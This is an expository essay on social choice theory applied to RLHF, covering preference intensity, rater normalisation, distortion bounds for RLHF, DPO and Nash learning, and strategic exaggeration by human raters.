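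*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the 60–40 example, A is better overall if each member of the majority has more than six times the weight of each member of the minority. Harsanyi's second argument does lead to equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any of the people involved. Choosing B over A would give this observer a 60% chance of losing 0.1 and a 40% chance of gaining 0.9, an expected gain of 0.30. But the observer must already be able to compare one person's gain with another's.

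Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles and may not measure how well off the outcomes leave them. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise unit before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. Either way, a rater who ticks "much better" hasn't ranked any gambles, so Harsanyi's argument supports averaging such labels only if they match the choices the rater would make between gambles.

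### Putting raters on one scale

One rater's "much better" may be another rater's "slightly better". If the 40% use numbers nine times as large as everyone else's for the same strength of preference, their real gap is 0.1, and A wins by 0.02. A wins whenever that factor is above six.

Summing the prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected would give more weight to raters with money to spare, because $5 matters more to a poor rater than to a rich one. Dollars therefore don't put raters' intensities on a common scale, although Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that adding people's valuations is natural once they are all in dollars.

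The best-known repair gives everyone an equal range. Each person's worst option gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between. Range voting works this way if voters use the whole scale. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen adopt the scaling but concede it is "arguably ad hoc". Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give it a stronger justification in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They weakened Arrow's axioms, mainly by dropping the part of independence that makes the collective ranking ignore intensity, and proved that the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms is to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. On this view, comparing the strength of two people's preferences between x and y requires knowing how both people compare x and y with other options.

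With only two answers, every rater gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other, so the sum always agrees with the majority. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Equal range therefore erases strength if a developer applies it to one pair at a time. Adding an answer C that everybody puts last can change the result. If the 60% value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0.1, 1 and 0, the averages are 0.64 for A and 0.94 for B, so B wins.

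It seems odd that C should affect the result, since nobody would choose it. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called equal-range scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because options like this can change the result. Their own measure sets each person's range using only the options, and lotteries over options, that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off. This excludes C, so both groups' gaps become 1 and A wins again. The two ways of giving raters an equal range therefore pick different winners from the same preferences.

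Peitler and Schlag derive one version of equal range that uses only the options on offer and another that uses every possible option. In support of the second version, they cite an example by the economist David Pearce, a choice between x and y for five children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, and x wins if the scale covers only x and y. If the scale also includes the possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, the extra toy counts for almost nothing, and y wins. This is a good reason to look beyond the options on offer, but somebody then has to decide which possibilities belong on the scale.

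In RLHF, the corresponding choice is whether to set each rater's range separately for every prompt or once for all prompts. Separate ranges put the scores of the best and worst birthday poems as far apart as those of the best and worst answers about a drug dose. A single range preserves the difference in importance, but raters then need to have seen prompts with similar stakes.

Equal variance is another option. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that one extreme answer has less influence on the scale. The following utilities already have equal ranges:

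| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.354 |
| 40% of raters | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.412 |

Under equal range, B wins by 0.70 to 0.68. Under equal variance, the majority's gap of 0.5 becomes 1.41 and the minority's gap of 0.8 becomes 1.94. The majority contributes 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85 in favour of A and the minority 0.4 × 1.94 = 0.78 in favour of B, so A wins. But if the developer adds a reworded copy of D, the standard deviations become 0.374 and 0.388, and B wins. This is a worry because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Copies don't affect equal range, which depends only on the best and worst answers.

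With a fixed budget, raters scale their own intensities. Suppose each rater divides 100 points among ten pairs, in proportion to the gaps. Majority raters have a gap of 0.1 on every pair, so they put 10 points on each. Minority raters have a gap of 0.9 on the pair A and B and 0.1 on each of the other nine, so they put 50 points on A and B. B wins, by an average of 20 points to 6. But if the minority had a gap of 0.9 on every pair, they would also put 10 points on each, and A would win by 6 to 4. A budget measures how much a pair matters to a rater relative to that rater's other concerns, so someone who cares a lot about everything has no more say than someone who cares a little about everything. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) develops a more elaborate scheme with repeated rounds. In each round, people choose how much weight their preferences get,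 and use tokens from equal budgets to pay for the loss that their influence causes others.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a practical reason for this kind of scaling, which is that nobody can outweigh the rest by reporting enormous numbers. Raters can still exaggerate within the limits. Giving everyone the same range also raises a moral objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is fair to treat a modest person eating cheap food as equal in welfare to someone whom only caviar will satisfy. Giving both the same range treats them as equal whenever each gets their favourite.

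Each of these repairs relies on a convention about how much say a person should have, not on a measurement of how the raters' feelings compare. A developer who averages graded labels has also adopted such a convention, even if only by coding "much better" as 3 for everybody.

### Rules that do not add

One response is to give every rater the same say, however strongly they feel. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule with these four properties: it gives a result for every combination of votes, it treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, and a change in someone's vote towards an option never hurts that option and breaks a tie in its favour. But each vote in May's theorem is +1 or −1. If people could submit strengths, adding them up would have the same properties, so the theorem doesn't show that strength should be left out.

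The better argument for equal votes is that a person's say in a joint decision shouldn't depend on temperament. Equal votes also don't require a common unit for measuring intensity. Sen thought rankings alone could be enough for an election but not for a planner who has to judge which outcome is better for people. Training a medical AI assistant seems closer to the planner's task, while deciding how a model should discuss a contested political question seems closer to an election, and the case for ignoring intensity is stronger there.

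Under Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment (2007), voters grade each option on a shared scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", and the method compares the median grades. It uses more information than a ranking but doesn't require adding grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that taking the median meets all of Arrow's conditions when raters give grades instead of rankings. But the median can overrule a majority. Suppose five raters grade A at 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the same raters, in the same order, grade B at 3, 3, 1, 4 and 4. Three of the five prefer A, but B has the higher median, 3 to A's 2.

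Medians help an intense minority less when the majority is united. In the 60–40 example, the majority might call A "excellent" and B "good", while the minority calls B "excellent" and A "poor". A's median is "excellent" and B's is "good", so A wins. Taking the median of comparisons helps the minority even less, because with an odd number of raters and no ties it always favours the majority's choice. If three raters record +1 for "A is slightly better" and two record −3 for "B is much better", the mean is −0.6, which favours B, but the median is +1, which favours A. NVIDIA's method of averaging the three most similar verdicts also gives +1, because it discards the two −3s.

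Median grades also depend on a comparison between people, since "good" has to mean the same thing to all of them. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* shows that an impossibility like Arrow's can return if people may have different thresholds for awarding grades.

Other rules favour the people who are worse off. Maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the option whose worst-off person does best. The result depends on how well off people are under each option, not only on the gaps between options. Suppose everyone has utility 0.1 under A, while under B the 60% have 0 and the 40% have 1. The gaps are still 0.1 and 0.9, and B has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.1. Maximin picks A because the worst-off people have 0.1 under A and 0 under B.

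Prioritarian rules are less extreme. They raise each person's utility to a power $r$ between 0 and 1 before adding, so that gains count for more when a person has less. With $r=\tfrac12$, A averages 0.32 and B 0.40, so B wins. With $r=\tfrac14$, A averages 0.56 and wins. A developer can't apply either kind of rule to a label that records only "A is much better than B", because the label doesn't show how good A and B are. A developer who wanted to favour the worse off would need separate ratings of each answer, such as those from PRISM's sliders, and would have to assume that the slider positions mean the same thing for every rater.

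### When raters are judges

So far, the raters have had something to gain or lose. If they are instead judging which of two answers contains the correct dose, choosing A is not unfair to the 40% who voted for B. Some raters are wrong, and the developer wants to know which ones.

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem supports majority voting in this case. If every judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For judges who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that majority rule is the most reliable rule under these assumptions if both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. But these assumptions are hard to meet, since most raters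 may miss the same well-hidden mistake.

The strength of a rater's preference can be evidence that the rater is right. Suppose that raters who say "much better" are right 90% of the time and raters who say "slightly better" are right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent and neither answer is favoured beforehand, the best rule weights each verdict by the log odds that it is right, which are 2.2 for "much better" and 0.2 for "slightly better". Two raters who strongly favour B then outweigh three who slightly favour A, by 4.4 to 0.6. If strong verdicts are no more accurate than weak ones, all five should count equally and A wins.

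A developer can check this by giving raters questions with known answers and recording how often each rater's strong verdicts are correct. No similar test can show whether one person's taste for brevity is stronger than another's taste for detail. For judges, differences in how people use a scale are partly a measurement problem, although Morreau warns that the grades of a jury or expert panel may not reflect its collective opinion if members have different thresholds.

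Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. This assumption fits raters who are checking a dose better than it fits Chatbot Arena's users, who vote by personal taste. Many labels reflect both taste and factual belief. A rater may strongly prefer an answer because it is friendly and because they wrongly believe its dose is safe. Greaves notes that some critics of Harsanyi argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. A single strength label combines the two, so the developer cannot defer to the rater's taste while correcting the mistaken belief.

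## How much average utility binary comparisons can lose

A developer who wants the highest average utility, for Harsanyi's reasons or others, may still have only binary labels. In the 60–40 example, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.9, B has the higher average but loses a majority vote. B can still win most binary comparisons if raters sometimes choose the answer they like less. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, members of the majority, who barely prefer A, choose it only 62% of the time, while members of the minority choose B 99% of the time. Overall, B wins 62% of comparisons. B keeps winning for any β up to about 16, above which the majority makes too few mistakes and A wins.

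Binary labels from a mixed group therefore hold some information about preference strength. The average utility a developer can lose by relying on that information is known fairly exactly, at least in the worst case.

### What the reward model learns from a divided group

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a reward model's scores follow the Borda ranking. Write $P(y\succ z)$ for the chance that a random rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$, and suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same pool. With unlimited labels, training minimises

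$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

If every answer can have its own score, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ must be zero at the minimum. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so one answer has a higher $r$ than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo found the same equation in 1929 while working on tournament results.

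The fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular other answer. When raters differ, there may be no set of scores that fits every pair. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate, which critics see as a bias towards blandness.

Real reward models can't give every answer its own score, and this limit can do more damage than the Borda rule itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a linear function of an answer's features can rank an answer below one that every rater thinks is worse.

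### Equal votes, unequal averages

Strength reaches the reward model only through the win rates. Each win rate is an average over raters,

$$P(\text{A}\succ\text{B})=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma\big(\beta(u_i(\text{A})-u_i(\text{B}))\big)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is rater $i$'s utility. If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the gap, this average would depend only on the average gap, and the win rate would show which answer is better on average. But the logistic curve flattens out. At β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better answer by 12 percentage points above an even split, and a gap of 1 raises it by 49. A preference ten times as strong has only four times the effect.

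Very different populations can therefore produce the same votes. With β = 5, A wins half the time in all three of these:

| Population | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone values A and B equally at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% value A at 1 and B at 0; 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 20% value A at 0 and B at 1; 80% value A at 0.1 and B at 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

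If each rater judges the pair once, adding raters won't help, because the developer would only see more evidence of an even split. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any choice curve that is not a straight line, including the curve for raters who never make mistakes.

Choice rates can reveal the gap for a single rater, but here the developer sees only the blend.

### The loss no method can avoid

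Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this costs. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that all raters have the same β. Write $\bar u(\pi)$ for the average utility that a model $\pi$ delivers, and $\pi_f$ for the model that training method $f$ produces from unlimited labels. The distortion of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\pi_f)}.$$

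Here $\Pi$ is the set of models close enough to the starting model, and the supremum is taken over every possible population, starting model and limit on drift. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best model. A distortion of 2.5 means that in the worst case users get 40% of the average utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable, as the second population in the table shows if we add many more answers that everybody values exactly as they value B. Every comparison is still an even split, so a developer can find A only by luck. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, which makes the ratio about 1.4, but with hundreds of answers a guess is almost always wrong and the ratio is close to 0.20/0.08, or 2.5.

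Gölz and colleagues make the majority's utility smaller and smaller, adjusting the sizes of the groups to keep every comparison even. In the limit, the ratio is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

and no method can guarantee anything better from one comparison per rater. The formula measures how much the choice curve bends, since it is the slope of the curve at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1.

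| β | Chance of choosing the better answer at a gap of 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because binary comparisons reveal how strongly raters prefer an answer only through their mistakes. If raters never err, even the best randomised voting rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers, and the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) remove the dependence on the number of answers by assuming that an answer's utility is a weighted sum of its $d$ features. Their best rule has a distortion of order $\sqrt d$, which is still a weak guarantee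 for language models, which use many features.

These ratios can make a loss sound bigger than it is. In the example above, the developer who misses A loses 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounds also cover only one prompt at a time, so they leave out any loss from misjudging which prompts matter most. And they assume that all raters' utilities share a unit, an assumption Arrow rejected.

### How far RLHF falls short

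With no limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF puts all probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable distortion (last column of the table), and always greater than the unavoidable distortion if there are at least three answers. For very consistent raters, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice the unavoidable distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

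A limit on drift can make this loss much larger. In a version of their example with β = 5, 97% of raters value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Raters prefer a to b 71% of the time. But suppose c appears in the developer's data about 150 times as often as either of the others. Nearly everything the reward model learns about a and b then comes from comparisons with c. Because b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% of the time against 3.2%), the reward model scores b above a.

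This would be harmless if training could move the model to c, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes c, the limit on drift leaves only a choice between a and b. RLHF picks b, and the average utility is 0.03 when it could have been 0.19. At β = 10, a similar example has a minority of 0.02% and a ratio of 500. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion grows exponentially with β. It can be infinite even at a fixed β if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

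Gölz and colleagues apply this last point to Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard also came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes from very different users. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so it doesn't draw its pairs independently. In theory, the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though they do not show that this has happened.

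### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no reward model in the usual sense. It treats training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its answer. The goal is a model that no rival within the same limit on drift can beat more than half the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. In the example with a, b and c, the method picks a, because a beats b.

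Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly the unavoidable minimum, whatever the starting model, the limit on drift or the way the developer draws pairs. The argument needs one inequality about the choice curve. Write $s=\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u-s\,v.$$

This holds because the curve is never steeper than β/4 and, for gaps between 0 and 1, never falls below the straight line that joins its two ends. Now let the Nash model play against the model with the highest average utility, $\pi^*$. The Nash model wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. Averaging the right-hand side over raters and answers gives

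$$0\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(\pi_{\text{Nash}})-s\,\bar u(\pi^*),$$

and therefore $\bar u(\pi^*)/\bar u(\pi_{\text{Nash}})\le \beta/(4s)$, which is the same formula as before. The corresponding proof for RLHF needs the inequality twice, because the Borda rule never sets the winner directly against the best answer, only both of them against the pool. This is where the square comes from.

Nash learning does not recover the missing preference strengths. In the 60–40 example with β = 20, A wins 53% of comparisons and Nash learning picks it, just as RLHF does. The guarantee is only that no other method can ensure a better result from the same labels.

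### A reply in defence of RLHF

The exponential result depends on a strange situation in which raters spend nearly all their time on an answer that the model almost never writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the result depends on that situation. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting very high and very low scores before the language model is trained on them. Their measure of mismatch, $B$, is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. If answers are at most 150 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, $B$ is about 5. In the regime they treat as representative, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. It could therefore grow exponentially with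 $\beta$ only if $B$ did too, which would require an enormous ratio.

With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, like that of the best possible method. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, spell out the conditions for this result:

- The developer clips the fitted rewards.
- Both answers in every pair are independent draws from the starting model.
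- Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β of at least 1.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.

"Of order β" also leaves room for a constant factor, so RLHF may still be several times worse than Nash learning.

A developer can try to meet the condition on the draws. OpenAI came fairly close with InstructGPT, whose raters mostly compared answers from the starting model. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers is further from meeting it. A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss under mismatch as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". This addresses the exponential result but does not reduce the unavoidable loss.

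### If tastes are symmetric

The populations behind the lower bound are lopsided, with a few people who care a great deal on one side and many who hardly care on the other. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ask what is possible if people's utilities are instead spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Economists' standard models of varied tastes often have this property.

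Under symmetry, an answer wins more than half of its comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher. Ordinary RLHF can still get the order wrong, because it fits a single Bradley–Terry model to a mixture of them. Aouad and colleagues show that when utility is linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted utility is a weighted average of the raters' utilities. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the raters with the strongest preferences get the least weight. Someone who is torn on most pairs has a variance of 0.25, while someone who chooses the same way 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01 and therefore about a twenty-fifth of the weight.

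Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses scores that put as many pairs as possible in the order the raters chose, ignoring the size of the score gap. Given symmetry and enough data, it ranks answers by their average utility. If utility is also linear in the features, it recovers the relative sizes of the gaps in average utility. In simulations with "digital twins" of real people, which did not assume symmetry, it reduced the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the population's true preference from 12% to 8%.

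This result depends mostly on symmetry, though. In another example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 and the rest prefer the alternative by a much larger amount, say 10. The first option then gives users 2.3 less utility on average than the alternative, but it wins 51% of comparisons when β is 1. Standard RLHF chooses it, and so would the sign estimator, which follows the majority on each pair. The same could happen with a format that a few blind users badly need and everyone else finds slightly clumsy. The developer couldn't tell from the binary labels that symmetry had failed.

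### If the developer knows who is asking

So far, the model has had to answer every user in the same way. Brodkey and colleagues consider a developer who knows which groups a user belongs to, perhaps from account settings, and can tailor answers to them. Suppose half of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. A policy that treats all users the same can average no more than 0.5, but one that uses each user's group can average 1.

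Their method keeps a separate policy for each group, blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. It needs one comparison per user. As the data grow, its distortion within every group is at most the minimum found by Gölz and colleagues, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. If the groups are unrelated to taste, knowing them does not help, and the old lower bound applies.

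Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real ratings, using 3,369 people's scores for four coffees as their utilities. They gave the algorithms one error-free simulated comparison per person, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the groupwise method. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for that group than no training. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.36 with Nash learning, 1.07 with the groupwise method and 1.74 with random choice.

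All of these losses are far below the worst case, which suggests that ordinary disagreements are much less lopsided than the ones in the proofs. But the study kept every policy fairly close to a random choice, which limits how much any method can lose. It also treated one person's score for a coffee as equal to the same score from anyone else.

### Asking slightly more

A developer can also infer how strongly raters prefer an answer by asking the same person more ordinal questions. In the populations with 20% on one side and 80% on the other, suppose each rater judged A against B twice, with independent mistakes. The two verdicts would agree 62% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. The higher agreement rate shows that the group is divided, but not which side feels strongly, because it is the same in both divided populations. Three verdicts per rater would show which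 side feels strongly. If the 20% strongly prefer A, 24% of raters choose A all three times and 19% choose B all three times. If the 20% strongly prefer B, the two figures are reversed.

In practice, raters asked the same question again would remember it and repeat their answer. Gölz and colleagues allow for this, and their lower bound still holds when each rater makes several comparisons, for a wide class of methods that includes RLHF and Nash learning. They leave open whether a more elaborate method could do better by tracking which comparisons came from the same rater.

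Halpern and colleagues describe two results of this kind, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and the other by a team whose first author is also named Ge. Both assume that utility is linear in known features. In the first, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and in the second they never err. With one comparison per rater, a developer cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is strongly divided. This matters to anyone who would rather give everybody a utility of 2 than give half of them 3 and the other half 1. With two comparisons per rater on varied pairs, and under mild further conditions, the developer can work out the whole distribution of tastes and then maximise average utility or any other measure of welfare.

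The developer also has to change how the model learns from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) looks at methods that, like DPO, train the language model directly on preferences. Full feedback from each type of user is enough to learn the best policy, but no loss function for this kind of training can both learn it reliably and use the data efficiently. Adding rater identities to a DPO dataset would therefore not be enough.

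Developers could also show raters three answers and ask for the best. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this reveals essentially everything about the distribution of utilities, again under structural conditions. For example, suppose everyone values a third answer, C, exactly as they value B, and each rater chooses an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 5, 33% of raters choose A if everyone is indifferent, 38% if a fifth of them love it, and 36% if a fifth of them hate it. All three populations looked identical in pairwise votes. But telling 38% from 36% takes more than two thousand labels on the same three answers, far more than developers usually collect.

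A "no preference" button would separate these populations with far fewer labels. If raters pressed it whenever the gap was below 0.2, the 80% who hardly care would all press it, and nearly every remaining vote would come from the 20% who do care. Even a developer who discarded the ties, as OpenAI did, would favour the answer with the higher average.

The button sorts preferences into only two sizes, so it would not help if the majority's gap were 0.3 and the minority's 0.9. It also works only if raters press it at about the same gap. If the 20% were quicker to say that they had no preference, their votes would be lost too. The developer would again have to ask whether one person's "slightly better" means the same as another's.

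## Exaggeration: what happens when raters want to steer the result

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 ("B is much better") to +3 ("A is much better"), and the developer adds up their scores. Two raters find A slightly better and each report +1. The third finds B much better and reports −3. The sum is −1, so B wins. If the scores are accurate, B also has the higher average utility.

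If one of A's supporters reports +3 instead of +1, the sum is +1 and A wins. Nobody can show that this rater exaggerated, because only the rater knows how much better A seemed. B's supporter can't exaggerate in response, having already given the lowest score. If all three raters use the ends of the scale, the scores are +3, +3 and −3, which is a majority vote with every vote multiplied by three.

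When only some raters exaggerate, they therefore gain and the honest raters lose, while if all of them exaggerate, the developer gets the binary label again. Universal exaggeration can also leave every rater worse off. Suppose there are three pairs like this one, and each rater takes a turn as the outnumbered person who feels strongly. If all report honestly, each rater wins the pair worth 3, loses two pairs worth 1, and comes out 1 ahead. If all exaggerate, the majority decides every pair and each rater comes out 1 behind. But a rater who exaggerates while the others stay honest wins all three pairs, so raters always have a reason to exaggerate.

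Exaggerating about two options is also easy. It can never backfire and requires no guess about how others will vote, as Darlington (2017) points out in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*. Darlington simulated 99 voters along a left–right line, 59 of whom preferred candidate A and 40 candidate B. Voters gave lower ratings to candidates further from them. With sincere ratings, A won with an average of 2.224 to B's 2.125. When the six voters furthest to B's side gave B the highest rating and A the lowest, B won with 2.208 to A's 2.166, and five would have been enough. Darlington expects the losing majority to retaliate until everybody votes this way, and concludes that one might as well use majority rule from the start.

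### Which rules keep raters honest

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority rule between two answers is strategyproof, because a rater who votes against their own preference can only help the answer they like less. Economists have spent fifty years working out which other rules are strategyproof.

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that even with two options, only a dictatorship, which always follows the same person, meets two conditions. The first is efficiency, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering somebody else's. The second is that each person does best on average by being honest if everyone else is. The result assumes that people's utilities are private and lie between 0 and 1, and that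 there are no payments.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient rule must add up utilities, perhaps with a different weight for each person. Unless one person has all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of no more than one half. Reporting 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst never hurts this person and sometimes changes the result in their favor. Someone who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 would report 1 and 0, widening the reported gap from 0.1 to 1.

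The theorem holds even when people's preferences are correlated, but it assumes that every combination of utilities is possible. That assumption fails when all raters want the model to give the correct drug dose, and such raters have no reason to mislead anyone.

For a single pair, Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a more direct argument for binary labels. Azrieli and Kim showed in 2014 that, with two options and independent preferences, weighted majority rules are the efficient ones among rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. These rules require only that people report which option they prefer. When preferences are correlated, some other rule may do better than simple majority voting.

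With three or more answers, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting even when they submit only rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that, among rules that do not use chance and can select any of the options, only dictatorships are strategyproof. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that this remains true if people submit numbers instead of rankings.

Allan Gibbard went on to study rules that use chance, and in 1977 he proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery over rules that either depend on one person's ranking or choose between two fixed options. In 1978 he proved a similar theorem for rules that can respond to strength of preference, if each person has finitely many possible reports. A scale from −3 to +3 meets this condition, but a report of exact utilities does not. Aanund Hylland covered exact utilities in 1980. He proved that, with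 at least three options, a strategyproof rule that always picks an option if everybody likes it best must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one person by lot and adopts their favourite, regardless of how strongly anyone prefers it.

Truthful rules can use strength if they sometimes reject an answer that everyone likes best. Feige and Tennenholtz's "quadratic lottery" does this for three answers. It draws one rater at random and looks at the value $\alpha$ that this rater gives to the middle answer, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. It then picks

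- the rater's best answer with probability $(4-\alpha^2)/6$
- the middle answer with probability $(1+2\alpha)/6$
- the worst answer with probability $(1-\alpha)^2/6$.

If the middle answer's true value is $v$ and the rater reports $\alpha$, the rater's expected utility is $\big(4-\alpha^2+v(1+2\alpha)\big)/6$, which is highest when $\alpha=v$. For example, a rater with $v=0.5$ has an expected utility of 0.79 when reporting honestly and 0.75 when reporting either 0 or 1. But the rule picks the best answer at most two-thirds of the time, even if all raters agree on which answer is best.

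Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combined this lottery with a random dictatorship. For three answers and many raters, with each rater's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the combination guarantees more than 66.0% of the best attainable total utility, while no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 64.1%. They also proved that no strategyproof rule of any kind can guarantee 94%. Recording strength can therefore improve the result even when every rater is strategic, but the proven gain in the worst case is only about two percentage points.

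### How people vote when they can exaggerate

Strategic voters would make little use of a fine scale. Núñez and Laslier show in *Preference Intensity Representation* that in large elections decided by adding up scores, two voting rules are strategically equivalent if they allow the same most extreme ballots, whatever ballots they allow in between. On this theory, organisers would learn no more from a slider with 100 positions than from two buttons. The equivalence fails in small electorates. An earlier version, *Overstating*, finds that voters in small groups need not exaggerate, although a finer scale still doesn't change the possible winners much. Both results concern elections with several candidates. When raters choose between only two answers, exaggerating can't backfire, whatever the size of the group.

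Real voters do not behave quite like this. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) had people at the 2012 French presidential election grade the candidates on one of four scales: 0 or 1; −1 to 1; 0 to 2; and 0 to 20. If everyone had used only the ends, converting the grades from one scale to another would have given similar results. The results differed, partly because negative grades had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* compares an experiment at the same election with a laboratory version in which participants earned money depending on who won. People used the different scales in similar ways only in the laboratory.

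Baujard and Lebon (2022) studied voters' motives directly in *Not-so-strategic voters*, using an experiment during the 2017 French presidential election. Insincere strategic votes made up less than 7% of the total. When expressing an opinion meant giving up any influence on the result, voters were twice as likely to express it as to vote strategically.

Voters in laboratory experiments can be more strategic. Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, found that people voted strategically when it was easy to work out how, but sincerely under single transferable vote, where this is hard to work out.

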